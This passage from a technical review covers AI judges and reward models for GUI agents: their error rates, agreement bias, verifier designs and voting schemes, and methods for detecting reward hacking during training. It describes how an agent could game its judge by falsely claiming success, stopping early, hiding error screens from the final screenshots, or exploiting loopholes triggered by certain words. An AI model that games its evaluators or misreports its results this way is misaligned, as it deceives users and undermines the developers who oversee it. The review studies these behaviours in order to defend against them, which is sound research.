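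This is still an inference from the ablations, because Sun and colleagues removed the agent's text but did not rewrite it. A more direct test would keep the actions and screenshots of failed runs, replace honest closing statements with false claims of success, and measure how many more runs the judge accepts.

### Agreement bias

Andrade and colleagues call the tendency of multimodal models to approve agents' flawed behaviour "agreement bias". They tested 14 models and model settings on about 1,300 traces from VisualWebArena and OSWorld. Recall ranged from 80% to 96%, but the false positive rate ranged from 22% for GPT-5 to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Lite.

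Their results suggest that the agent's persuasion does not fully explain the bias. The bias remained when the judges' input left out the agent's own commentary and described its actions with data from the web page. It also appeared when the judge and the agent came from different model families, so a judge's preference for its own style or reasoning does not fully explain it either.

Ignorance of the task does not explain these errors well either, because the models could describe sensible ways to complete it when they saw only the task and an initial screenshot. When they saw the whole run, they often argued that its flawed behaviour was acceptable. Andrade and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to confuse what is true with what pleases people, but they did not test this.

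The size of the bias is less certain than its direction, because the reference labels came from the benchmarks' scripts instead of people. Andrade and colleagues corrected clear faults in the VisualWebArena scripts, after which the scripts agreed almost perfectly with human labels on a separate set of traces. They do not describe similar corrections for OSWorld, so overly strict scripts may have inflated the false positive rate there.

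They also found that the bias was worse with weaker judges and on runs from stronger agents. If the bias also grows with agent strength during training, a fixed judge may become easier to fool as the policy improves, even before the policy learns a specific way to exploit it.

### One judge's 53 errors

The Youtu-Agent Team looked for causes by examining 53 errors that GLM-4.5V made on *CUARewardBench*.

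| Cause | Errors | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 19 (35.8%) | The agent correctly set the decimal separator to a comma. The judge recognised this and then talked itself out of it. | False negative |
| Visual understanding | 16 (30.2%) | The agent's strike-through missed the last few characters. | False positive |
| Understanding of actions | 9 (17.0%) | The agent clicked "OK" in a dialog box, but the judge thought it had not confirmed. | False negative |
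| Missing knowledge | 8 (15.1%) | The user wanted larger text, and the agent magnified the whole screen. The judge did not know that Ubuntu has separate settings for these. | False positive |
| Evidence not on screen | 1 (1.9%) | The agent compressed an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot showed the file size. | False negative |

The judge used the stricter SE-WSM prompt. Its published error rates imply 22 false positives and 32 false negatives on the whole benchmark, so the 53 errors are nearly all of its mistakes, and most are successful runs that it rejected. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of why lenient judges accept failures.

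The nine misunderstood actions also show why a judge needs some record of what the agent did. With this prompt, GLM-4.5V had to infer the actions by comparing consecutive screenshots. The Youtu-Agent Team suggests marking the click positions on the images. In Sun and colleagues' tests, removing such marks did no harm, probably because those judges could also read the actions as text.

### Differences by platform, failure type and length

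On the hard part of OSReward, judges were least accurate on Windows runs and most accurate on phone runs. Perception errors, in which the agent misreads the screen, were the hardest to catch, followed by action errors, in which the agent has the right plan but clicks or types the wrong thing. Reasoning and planning errors were easier to catch.

Sun and colleagues explain this by noting that a bad plan shows up in the agent's text, while an agent that misreads a number still writes a coherent account of it. In one of their traces, the agent reached the right Yahoo Finance page for Nvidia but misread both the stock's beta, a measure of risk, and the period it covered. The judge has to read the screenshot to notice such errors.

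Planning errors are still a large part of the problem because they are common. Annotators found them in 86% of OSReward's failed runs, often alongside other errors.

Errors may also depend on the software. On *CUARewardBench*, the published figures imply that GLM-4.5V with the stricter prompt accepted 4 of 14 failed runs in LibreOffice Writer and 1 of 19 failed runs that involved several applications. These counts are too small to establish a difference, but Writer tasks may be harder to judge because success can depend on a few characters of formatting.

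Judges are less accurate on long runs, at least when measured against OSWorld's scripts. Sun and colleagues pooled the verdicts of eight judges and found that accuracy fell from 76% to 57% once a run passed 16 steps, while what they call the false positive rate rose from 20% to 37%. This rate appears to be the share of all runs that were false positives. The judges misjudged 43% of long runs, and 88% of their errors on OSWorld were false positives, so false positives would make up about 38% of long runs, close to the reported 37%. If so, the judges accepted an even larger share of the failed runs.

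One proposed explanation for the decline is that the last five screenshots cannot confirm that a long task is complete. This is plausible, but adding screenshots did not help on OSReward. Long tasks also tend to have more requirements, and a script may check one too strictly or a judge may overlook one.

### Successes that judges reject

False negatives often occur when a judge requires a particular method of doing the task. Andrade and colleagues found that a stricter version of their judge rejected a run in which the agent, asked to buy the cheapest product, bought the first search result. The benchmark's script checked only part of the final state and accepted the run, so by that standard the rejection was a false negative. But the agent had been lucky, and rejecting such runs discourages a habit that fails when the first result is not the cheapest.

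In another of their examples, the agent was on its way to a correct result, but the judge approved only after the agent took extra steps to check the product's attributes. This delay is fairly harmless when the agent can respond to the judge during the run. An ORM scores the run only at the end, so the same strictness would leave the agent without a reward.

Judges can also add requirements the user never stated. Rosset and colleagues asked an agent to find a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by the event's artists on Spotify. An early version of their verifier also required ticket information, a link to the event and Spotify links. It also failed runs for overly literal reasons, such as the agent not distinguishing an apartment from a rental unit.

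Judges can also wrongly reject successful runs that contain many detours. Sun and colleagues included such runs in their hard set, and their prompt told judges that retries and loops do not by themselves mean failure. GPT-5.2 still accepted only 30% of the hard successes. Long desktop runs are especially hard to judge because the judge has to work out which early mistakes the agent later corrected and which remain in the final file.

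### Which errors could a policy learn to cause?

A policy can exploit a judge's error if it can repeatedly produce the kind of run that the judge usually accepts by mistake, and if doing so is easier than completing the task. Stopping early and claiming success meets these conditions best, because it works on almost any task and saves effort. Skipping a comparison and inventing a plausible answer are similar. None of these requires the agent to control how a page looks.

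After a failed edit, a policy could also learn to save the file or return to a page that looks normal, so that the last five screenshots contain no error message. The LibreCAD run shows that this can work by accident, and training would reinforce the sequence each time it earned a reward.

The policy can exploit gaps in the judge's knowledge on a narrower range of tasks. If the judge always accepts a magnified screen when the user asked for larger text, the policy can learn to magnify the screen, but this will not help with shopping tasks. The policy can also exploit side effects that make success more likely, such as putting every blue kettle in the basket. An accidental extra click adds no reward, so training does not particularly encourage it.

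When a judge's verdict changes on rereading the same run, the change is mostly noise and doesn't push the policy in a consistent direction. Agreement bias is more consistent. On VisualWebArena, Andrade and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts reduced the false positive rate only from 53% to 52%, so most of these false positives were not one-off errors.

False negatives can also shape the policy. If a judge consistently rejects unusual routes, the policy will learn conventional ones, and if the judge requires visible confirmation, the policy will learn to open the basket before stopping. This can improve the agent's work, but it can also teach the agent to add pointless checks or avoid a faster method that the judge wrongly rejects.

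## Which ways of building a judge reduce its errors?

Judges make fewer errors when they have to find evidence for each requirement separately, and training can teach a small judge to reject many failures it used to accept. Voting helps mainly when the developer discards the runs on which the judges disagree. Most of these improvements come with either more rejected successes or more model calls. The evidence comes largely from stored traces, but *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also used its judge as the reward in training, and this produced better agents than using either of two other judges.

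### Criteria first, then evidence

Most of the judges described so far read a trace once and answer. The Universal Verifier of Rosset and colleagues splits the work into a series of smaller model calls. The steps below show how it judged the face-wash task, in which the agent had to find the product a magazine recommended and buy it on Amazon.

1. A model writes the criteria from the task alone, without seeing the run. Here there are three: identify the recommended face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase up to the point of payment. Each is worth a number of points.
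2. A model scores the run on these criteria using only the agent's text and actions.
3. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion. The tenth screenshot gets 10 for the magazine's recommendation and 0 for both Amazon criteria, while the last one gets 10 for the purchase.
4. For each criterion, the program keeps the few most relevant screenshots, and a model writes down what they show. If two are equally relevant, the later one takes precedence because it is more likely to be up to date.
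5. A model compares the criteria with this evidence and drops any that turn out not to apply. For example, a criterion about the price of a window seat counts only if a suitable flight exists.
6. A model scores the run again, this time with the visual evidence, which overrides the agent's claims. The agent lost a point here for writing "Caron" when the screen said "Cardon".
7. A separate pass looks for side effects, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might wrongly do.
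8. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The verifier scores the run twice because a judge that has the screenshots may find support for a claim the agent had no basis for making. If the two scores differ, the verifier checks the claim more closely.

The points correspond to the CUAVerifierBench label for how well the agent worked, and the final verdict corresponds to the label for whether the user got the result. An ORM needs only the final verdict, but keeping the two separate makes the judge less likely to reward effort as if it were success.

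#### Repairing the criteria

Errors in the criteria affect every later step. One common error was inventing requirements, as an early version of the verifier did in the Eventbrite and Spotify task. The run lost three points on the invented requirements and failed with 5 out of 9. With the repaired criteria, it scored 5 out of 6, above the 80% that Rosset and colleagues require for good execution. To prevent this error, they told the model to include only what the task requires.

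Another error was penalising the same mistake several times. One agent had to find the member of NSYNC or the Backstreet Boys with the longest last name and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. If the next criterion requires the net worth of the right person, the agent loses those points too. The repaired verifier judges each criterion by the information the agent had at that step, so it deducts points only for choosing the wrong name. The separate outcome verdict can still record that the final answer is wrong.

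Early versions also wrote the criteria and scored the run in a single call. The model tended to write criteria that fitted what the agent had done, so the verifier now writes them before it sees the run.

#### How much of the gain comes from the design?

The verifier's FPR is close to zero, which Rosset and colleagues attribute to its design rather than the model that runs it. Their results on the 140 in-house traces allow a fairer test of this claim, because they ran the verifier with the same models as the older judges.

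| Model | Older judge | Older judge's FPR | Older judge's FNR | Verifier's FPR | Verifier's FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager | 45% | 24% | 36% | 12% |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager | 10% | 44% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 0% | 28% |

The design lowers both error rates with every model, whereas the stricter prompt for GLM-4.5V lowered one rate only by raising the other. But with GPT-4o the verifier still accepts 36% of the failures, so an FPR near zero also requires a strict model. Giving GPT-4o the criteria written by GPT-5.2 only reduces this to 34%, which suggests that the strictness comes mainly from the scoring. The verifier's advantage is probably somewhat smaller on new tasks, because its developers tuned it on these traces.

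The contribution of each step is unclear. Rosset and colleagues estimate informally that better criteria accounted for about half of the gain in kappa, but their ablations swap the models without removing any steps. Small differences are also hard to interpret, because kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 when they repeated the test with identical prompts. They attribute this to the model writing different criteria each time. In training, a developer could write the criteria once per task and use them for every attempt, so that GRPO does not compare attempts scored on different criteria.

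The verifier needs many model calls. It took 65 to judge a trace with 47 screenshots and three criteria, although 47 of those calls each rate a single screenshot and can run in parallel on a smaller model. At that rate, a training run with 51,200 attempts would need about 3.3 million calls. Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier only on stored traces, so its effect as a training reward is unknown.

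### Milestones in OS-Themis

OS-Themis also breaks a run into parts, but it chooses the parts after seeing the run. It divides the work among four roles, all played by general vision-language models.

The Selector picks a few steps as milestones and writes down what should have happened at each. For the kettle task, it might write that the results are sorted by price, the product page shows a blue kettle, and the basket contains that kettle. The Verifier checks each milestone using the screenshots from just before and after the step. The Reviewer then looks for gaps, such as a missing check for cheaper blue kettles on the list, and can send the milestones back for revision. Finally, the Judge reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

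Choosing milestones while looking at the run could make the judge too lenient, a problem Rosset and colleagues found when one model call both wrote and scored the criteria. The Reviewer, which checks for requirements that the milestones leave out, is a partial safeguard.

Li and colleagues tested OS-Themis on 1,409 stored traces from five benchmarks, 700 of them successes, using the results of the benchmarks' scripts as labels. Going by the published precision and recall, OS-Themis accepted about 6% of the failures and rejected 18% of the successes with Qwen3-VL-235B in every role. The same model accepted 12% of the failures and rejected 29% of the successes when it followed the ZeroGUI method and judged only the final two screenshots. With the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, OS-Themis accepted slightly more of the failures than ZeroGUI did (11% against 9%), and its only advantage was that it accepted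 more of the successes.

Removing one role at a time shows how the roles affect the errors of the large version.

| Version | FPR | FNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four roles | 6% | 18% | 88.0% |
| No Selector: the Verifier checks every step | 22% | 11% | 83.3% |
| No Verifier: all milestones count as reached | 26% | 10% | 81.9% |
| No Reviewer | 15% | 12% | 86.9% |
| No Judge: every milestone must pass | 1% | 95% | 52.5% |

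The Reviewer adds only about one point of accuracy, but it cuts the FPR by more than half and raises the FNR by six points. Li and colleagues chose this trade-off because they consider false positives more harmful in training. Requiring every milestone is a bad rule, as the last row shows. Agents often miss a milestone and still complete the task, so this version rejects nearly every success.

#### Results as a training reward

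Li and colleagues then trained two small agents with GRPO on 96 Android tasks, with four attempts at each task. They compared OS-Themis with ZeroGUI and with SEAgent, an open model trained to judge agents. The table gives the agents' success rates on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks checked by scripts.

| Reward in training | Qwen3-VL-4B agent | Qwen3-VL-8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.3% | 47.6% |
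| SEAgent | 47.8% | 50.0% |
| ZeroGUI, run by Qwen3-VL-235B | 46.1% | 51.7% |
| OS-Themis, run by Qwen3-VL-8B | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OS-Themis, run by Qwen3-VL-235B | 51.3% | 54.7% |

In a larger experiment with 1,024 training tasks, the smaller agent reached 55.6%, a gain of 10.3 points. Scripts scored these tests, so the agents got better at the tasks and not just at earning rewards from OS-Themis. They may still have exploited OS-Themis on some tasks, and Li and colleagues warn that a policy could find screens that the models behind it misjudge.

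Accuracy on stored traces only roughly predicted these results. ZeroGUI with the large model and OS-Themis with the small one were almost equally accurate on the 1,409 traces (79.6% and 79.3%), yet the agents trained with OS-Themis finished 4.8 and 1.7 points ahead. This may be partly because OS-Themis was three points more accurate on the phone traces, the only kind relevant to this training. The difference may also be due to chance, since the scores have no error ranges.

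Li and colleagues also used OS-Themis to select training data. They collected 15,110 Android runs and fine-tuned the same two models on only the runs it accepted, which raised the models' scores by 6.9 and 5.0 points. Fine-tuning on all the runs made both models worse.

OS-Themis needs fewer calls than the Universal Verifier on a long run because it checks only the milestones. It still needs about one call per milestone and at least one for each of the other roles, and every revision adds more calls.

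### Does the choice of screenshots matter?

Rosset and colleagues attribute their verifier's advantage to how it selects screenshots. In tests by Sun and colleagues, however, giving judges the last three screenshots, the last five, or the first and the last two made little difference. These findings are compatible because the two teams changed different things.

Sun and colleagues changed which images went into a single call but kept the agent's full text, so the judge still had to find the decisive detail itself and could rely on the agent's account if it missed that detail. The Universal Verifier searches the whole run for evidence on each criterion, describes that evidence in separate calls and lets it override the agent's text. Extra images alone do not have the same effect. The WebVoyager judge gets up to 30 screenshots in one call, and with GPT-4o it is still very lenient.

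Nobody has yet shown how much selecting screenshots for each criterion contributes to the Universal Verifier's performance. In an appendix, Rosset and colleagues attribute that performance to the combination of criteria, double scoring and a separate outcome decision. A direct test would keep all three but give every criterion the last five screenshots instead of selected ones.

The OS-Themis version without a Selector comes closer to such a test. Its Verifier checks every step, so no evidence is missing, but the FPR rises from 6% to 22%. Li and colleagues explain that the many correct but unimportant steps obscure the one failure that matters. However, the Selector also writes the goal for each milestone, and removing only these goals raised the FPR to about 16%. Telling the judge what to check at each milestone may therefore help at least as much as selecting the milestones.

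### Voting

A developer can also combine the verdicts of several judges without changing the judges themselves. *CUARewardBench* proposes a "unanimous prompt ensemble" of three judges: GLM-4.5V with the lenient ZeroGUI prompt, GLM-4.5V with the stricter SE-WSM prompt, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the stricter prompt. The ensemble labels a run a success or a failure only if all three judges agree, and otherwise gives no verdict.

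The remaining verdicts are fairly reliable, with a precision of 89.8% and a negative predictive value (NPV) of 93.3%. But the published rates imply that the ensemble decides only 178 of the 272 traces.

| | All three accept | All three reject | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 139 successes | 79 | 6 | 54 |
| 133 failures | 9 | 84 | 40 |

The ensemble leaves 94 traces, or 35%, undecided. A majority vote of the same three judges decides every trace, but it accepts 20% of the failures, compared with 7% for the ensemble. The majority vote is right on 83.1% of the traces, only about one percentage point more than GLM-4.5V alone with the lenient prompt.

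Running one judge twice is much less effective than combining different judges. When two runs of GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt had to agree, they had a precision of 84.3% and an NPV of 82.3%.

Sun and colleagues got a similar result with stronger judges. A majority vote of the best three was about one point more accurate than the best single judge, but cost several times as much. The judges tend to be wrong on the same traces, so adding a second and third often doesn't correct the first one's mistake.

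They also calculated that, for 99% of the traces, at least one judge in the pool was right. This figure is weak evidence of how well a better voting rule could do, because the pool contains both very lenient and very strict judges. A pool of just two programs, one that always accepts and one that always rejects, would score 100% on the same measure.

Having a single judge reason for longer helps about as much as voting. In four comparisons by Sun and colleagues, a higher reasoning setting added 2.8 points for the weakest model and 0.4 for the strongest.

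Unanimity works better than a majority because it discards disputed runs instead of forcing a verdict on them. In GRPO, a developer could leave the disputed runs out of the group and sample more. If verdicts disagreed as often on the policy's runs as on the benchmark's traces, getting the same number of undisputed runs would take about 53% more runs, each needing three verdicts. The discarded runs would not be a random sample, though, and might include unusual but correct solutions, which the policy would then never learn from.

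Requiring unanimity also doesn't protect against a trick that fools all three judges. Such a trick is more likely to exist because two of the three are the same model with different prompts. *CUARewardBench* tests the ensemble only on stored traces and acknowledges that the ensemble has not been validated in reinforcement learning.

### Training a small judge

Sun and colleagues trained judges, called OS-Shepherd, to provide a reward that is cheap and hard to fool. They trained them on runs where nearly all of a set of strong judges had agreed, using agents built on five model families. This is the same idea as the unanimous ensemble, but here disputed runs can be discarded without harm because nobody needs a verdict on them.

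Training then had two stages. In the first, Qwen3.5-9B learned to imitate a strong judge's written reasoning and verdict on 96,600 examples from about 70,000 traces. In the second, it trained with GRPO on about 3,100 traces, most of them false successes. The model misjudged these traces by default but sometimes got them right when it sampled several answers, so it could learn from its own correct attempts. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong one in the right format, and 0 for any other output.

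The table compares the result with other judges on the hard part of OSReward. The cost is for 51,200 verdicts, or 200 updates of 16 tasks with 16 attempts at each task.

| Judge | Success recall | Fail recall | Balanced accuracy | Cost of 51,200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B before training | 97.7% | 14.1% | 55.9% | $68 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 66.3% | 57.6% | 61.9% | $68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.0% | 44.4% | 65.2% | about $100 |
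| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 67.7% | 67.0% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% | about $4,000 |

Both stages together raised fail recall from 14.1% to 57.6%, so the judge now rejects about 114 of the 198 hard failures, up from 28. But it also accepts only 57 of the 86 hard successes, down from 84. Balanced accuracy rose by just six points, so the judge became much stricter but only somewhat better at telling success from failure. Sun and colleagues say that the second stage in particular changed which errors the judge makes but hardly changed how well it discriminates overall.

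The benefit is clearer on the full benchmark, where the FPR fell from 40% to 14% and overall accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%, although the FNR rose from 1% to 13%. A larger version with 35 billion parameters did about as well, so the training mattered more than the size.

OS-Shepherd-9B is cheaper than the strongest judges, but a judge does not need special training to be cheap. Gemini 3 Flash costs nearly as little and is slightly more accurate on the full benchmark, at 87.0%. On the hard traces, OS-Shepherd has the higher plain accuracy, 60.2% against 57.0%, because 70% of those traces are failures, which favours a strict judge. Gemini 3 Flash has the higher balanced accuracy. A developer might still choose OS-Shepherd because it rejects more of the false successes, or because its public weights let a laboratory run it on its own hardware.

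Broader training data probably helps too, as the poor results of the Chrome-trained SE-WSM-7B suggest. OS-Shepherd's data covers websites, phones and three desktop systems. Sun and colleagues found that OS-Shepherd also caught more failures than ordinary Qwen judges on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, which contributed no tasks to its training. But a judge trained on labels its teachers agreed on can also learn the mistakes they all share. Sun and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd only on stored traces and did not train an agent with it.

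### Probing the live software

All of these judges are limited to what the trace contains, so better criteria will not help if the final state, such as the size of a compressed image file, never appeared on screen.

A judge with access to the software could check the file. ProRe provides this access through a second agent, which answers a model's questions about the final state. For the kettle task, the questions might be what is in the basket and whether the shop sells a cheaper blue kettle. The second agent would open the basket, repeat the search sorted by price, and report what it saw. The judge in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (February 2026) also interacts with the live environment.

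To fool a judge that collects its own screenshots, a policy would have to leave the software itself in a state that looks right. A confident closing sentence or a tidy last screenshot is no longer enough.

The benefit is hard to measure with the usual benchmarks of stored traces. Only one of the 53 GLM-4.5V errors analysed in *CUARewardBench* came from missing evidence, but that probably understates the problem. If a failure never appeared on screen, the people who labelled the traces could easily have missed it too, and the benchmark would count the judge's mistake as a correct verdict.

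Probing also makes each verdict take more time and compute, because the second agent needs its own run and the training system must keep the environment open until that run finishes. The second agent can misread the screen, as the first one did. It can also change what it is checking, such as by marking an email as read, so a developer would need to give it a copy of the environment or restrict it to actions that don't change the environment's state. Copying is feasible for a virtual machine but not for a live online shop.

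## How can one tell whether the agent is learning to exploit its judge?

The surest way to tell is to label new runs during training and check whether failures make up a growing share of the runs that the judge accepts. Neither the reward nor the judge's score on a fixed set of traces can show this. Most experiments that found a policy exploiting its judge did not involve GUI agents, but many of their methods would also suit them.

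### What a fixed set of traces leaves out

The traces in a set such as OSReward come from agents that were not trained against the judges being tested. Reinforcement learning pushes the agent toward runs that the judge accepts, including failures that it accepts by mistake, and such failures may be rare in the set or missing from it. Repeating the test halfway through training will give the same score, apart from some randomness, because neither the judge nor the traces have changed.

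*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states the problem formally for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier, usually a program, accepts or rejects each answer. For every prompt x and response y, the verdict R(x, y) and the true correctness c(x, y) are fixed at 0 or 1. The set of wrong responses that the verifier accepts therefore stays the same throughout training, while the policy π changes how often it produces them. In this notation, the false positive rate during training is

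FPR(π) = P(R = 1 | c = 0), with responses drawn from π.

A fixed set of traces gives this rate for the agents that produced them, and the rate for the trained policy can be very different.

Even an accurate FPR for the untrained policy would not predict how much hacking follows. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) trained a language model on 64 prompts with a verifier that accepted the correct answer to each prompt and exactly one wrong answer. Hacking increased as more prompts shared the same wrong answer, even though the FPR stayed the same. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so it depended on behavior learned on one prompt carrying over to others. This suggests that a judge that accepts false closing statements on every task is probably more dangerous than one that makes the same number of mistakes, each specific to one program.

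The policy can exploit a loophole only if it finds it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes one loophole, triggered by a particular word, that cut the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. With another, triggered by a polite opening, the share levelled off at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a third loophole that worked only half the time. In one experiment with a binary judge on maths problems, five of ten training runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Because chance affects the outcome, one clean training run is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

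### Two ways for the reward to rise

Suppose a judge accepts 93% of successful runs, and the agent starts with a success rate of 30% and an FPR of 29%. The mean reward is then 0.93 × 0.30 + 0.29 × 0.70 = 0.48. The table shows two ways training could raise it.

| | Start | The agent improves | The agent exploits the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| FPR on the agent's own runs | 29% | 29% | 75% |
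| Accepted successes per 100 runs | 27.9 | 55.8 | 27.9 |
| Accepted failures per 100 runs | 20.3 | 11.6 | 52.5 |
| Mean reward | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| False share of accepted runs | 42% | 17% | 65% |

As with the two kettle policies, the exploiting agent earns the higher reward. But if its FPR had risen only to 56%, it would have earned 0.67, the same as the agent that doubled its success rate. The judge's score on the original traces would be the same in all these cases.

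New labels easily distinguish an agent that has improved from one that has exploited its judge. Among 20 accepted runs, a developer would expect to find three or four failures in the first case and 13 in the second. Multiplying the mean reward by the share of accepted runs that truly succeeded gives the rate of rewarded successes. This rate rises from 28% to 56% in the first case and stays at 28% in the second.

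Hacking is much harder to detect when it has just begun. A developer would need about 600 labelled runs from each of the two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the false share from 42% to 50%.

The false share can also fall while the judge becomes easier to fool. If true success rose to 60% and the FPR rose to 50%, only 26% of the accepted runs would be failures, because the agent fails less often. The developer could detect the higher FPR only by also labeling some rejected runs to estimate how many failures the judge still catches.

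### Labelling runs from each checkpoint

The agent should attempt the same tasks at each checkpoint, because a change in the tasks could otherwise look like a change in the judge's error rate. Annotators should receive runs from different checkpoints in mixed order, without the judge's verdicts or the checkpoint numbers. If they label all the early runs first, their standards may drift before they reach the later ones.

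Sun and colleagues spent about 47 minutes of human work per trace on OSReward. At that rate, labelling 50 accepted runs from each of ten checkpoints would take nearly 400 hours. A developer could save time by using one annotator per run and adding a second only for uncertain cases, since the aim is to find a trend rather than publish a benchmark.

A limited search found no study that relabelled a GUI agent's runs at successive checkpoints in this way. The closest measurements in GUI training compare the judge with scripts.

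### Comparing the reward with an independent grader

A second judge can do much of the labelling as long as its verdicts do not affect training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used this method on written answers to medical and science questions. Each question had a weighted list of criteria, called a rubric, and a training judge decided which criteria an answer met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same criteria to the same answers for evaluation only.

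Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, against a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and separately against a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). The weak judge's verdicts had matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical judgements and 76% of science judgements. The stronger judge's verdicts had matched it on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge now counted as met but had not counted at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated

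exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off, but with the strong judge the two stayed close. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained against the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained against the strong judge kept improving to the end. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise in medical exploitation.

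The upward trend is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level of 39%, which does not by itself measure hacking. Selecting criteria whose verdict has just turned positive also picks up the judge's random mistakes, so some new credits would be wrong even if the model had learned nothing.

The measure is sensitive because it counts only new credits. In the exploiting case above, the false share of all accepted runs rises from 42% to 65%, but failures account for the entire net increase in acceptance. For a GUI agent, a single run may change from rejected to accepted only because of randomness in the agent or the judge. A developer could instead give the agent eight attempts at each task, find the tasks on which acceptance rose most, and have people label the runs on those tasks first.

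#### When the second grader has the same weakness

Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes, as Sun and colleagues found on GUI traces. If a policy fools the ORM with a false closing statement, the same statement may fool the second judge, and comparing the two would then show no gap. A better second judge would have evidence that the ORM lacks, such as every screenshot in the run or access to the live software.

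A second judge that uses the same rubric also can't catch errors that the rubric misses. Mahmoud and colleagues found that after training with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Similarly, if two judges check only whether the cheapest blue kettle is in the basket, a GUI agent could satisfy both by adding every blue kettle. At least one judge should therefore assess the run against the user's instruction without the ORM's rubric.

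People can then focus on the runs where the graders disagree. They should also read a random sample of the runs that both graders accept, because those runs will contain any mistakes the graders share.

#### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal computed from the policy's own probabilities. They had the policy write ten answers to each question with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In simplified form, the "self-internalization gap" is

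average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

The gap is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. In all four training runs, the gap had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's own reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not indicate that training should stop earlier.

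A stalled gap suggests that the policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but it does not show why. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this measure only on written answers. For a GUI agent, the calculation would have to cover whole sequences of actions, and each task would need a written list of success criteria.

### Script checks and the UI-TARS-2 benchmarks

Running scripts alongside the judge provides the most direct evidence available from GUI training. In the SeekJudge experiments, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 30.1 percentage points, while the pass rate on OSWorld's scripts rose by only 5.1. Overly strict scripts could explain part of this difference. If OSWorld's scripts were as strict as the web scripts in AgentRewardBench, which rejected 44% of successes and accepted about 4% of failures, a true gain of about 10 points in the success rate would appear as a 5.1-point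 gain in the pass rate. That is still a third of the rise in acceptance, so the judge was very probably accepting a larger share of failures by the end of training.

ByteDance had no such scripts for its general website tasks, but it could test the trained agent on benchmarks that do have them. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* compares the agent with the version from before the final reinforcement learning stage, which had learned only from examples. The score rose from 43.0% to 47.5% on OSWorld's desktop tasks and from 64.6% to 73.3% on AndroidWorld's phone tasks.

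These gains are better evidence than the rising reward or the manual inspection, because the ORM did not score the benchmark runs. If the agent had learned to stop early and claim success on every kind of task, its scores should have fallen. The agent also improved on desktops and phones, even though most of the browsing and general website tasks took place in a browser. This suggests that it learned some generally useful skills.

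The sizes of the gains are uncertain. OSWorld has 369 tasks and AndroidWorld has 116, so the agent completed about 17 more tasks on the first and 10 more on the second. If the scores before and after training were independent samples, the 95% margins would be about plus or minus 7 points for the first gain and 12 for the second, so either true gain could be zero. The agent probably did improve overall, because using the same tasks both times should make the real margins narrower, and its score on a third benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, also rose from 83.7% to 88.2%.

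It is less clear that the ORM caused the improvement. ByteDance trained separate copies of the model on browsing questions, general website tasks, games and other kinds of work, then merged them by taking a weighted average of their parameters. The ORM rewarded only the copy for general website tasks. The benchmark scores seem to come from the merged model, so the improvement could have come from any of the copies. Averaging may also have weakened an exploit that only the ORM-trained copy had learned, so the merged model could behave better than that copy.

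The benchmark scores also don't measure how the agent behaved on the 690 training websites. An agent can become better at finding buttons and menus, which helps everywhere, and also learn to skip price comparisons on shopping sites because the ORM seldom detects the omission. Its OSWorld score would still rise, because OSWorld doesn't test whether the agent can find the cheapest product.

ByteDance could have tested this by running several checkpoints of the ORM-trained copy on web tasks scored by scripts, such as those in WebArena, and having the ORM judge the same runs. If the ORM's acceptance rate had risen much faster than the script pass rate, the ORM would have been losing accuracy on this agent. ByteDance would still have needed hand-labelled runs from the training websites to find exploits that aren't possible in WebArena's tasks.

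### An exact checker on every run

In a laboratory task, researchers can know the true outcome of every run. In the robotics experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, this showed that the judge was giving rewards before the robot had finished its nut-assembly task. GUI judges make a similar error when they accept incomplete tasks.

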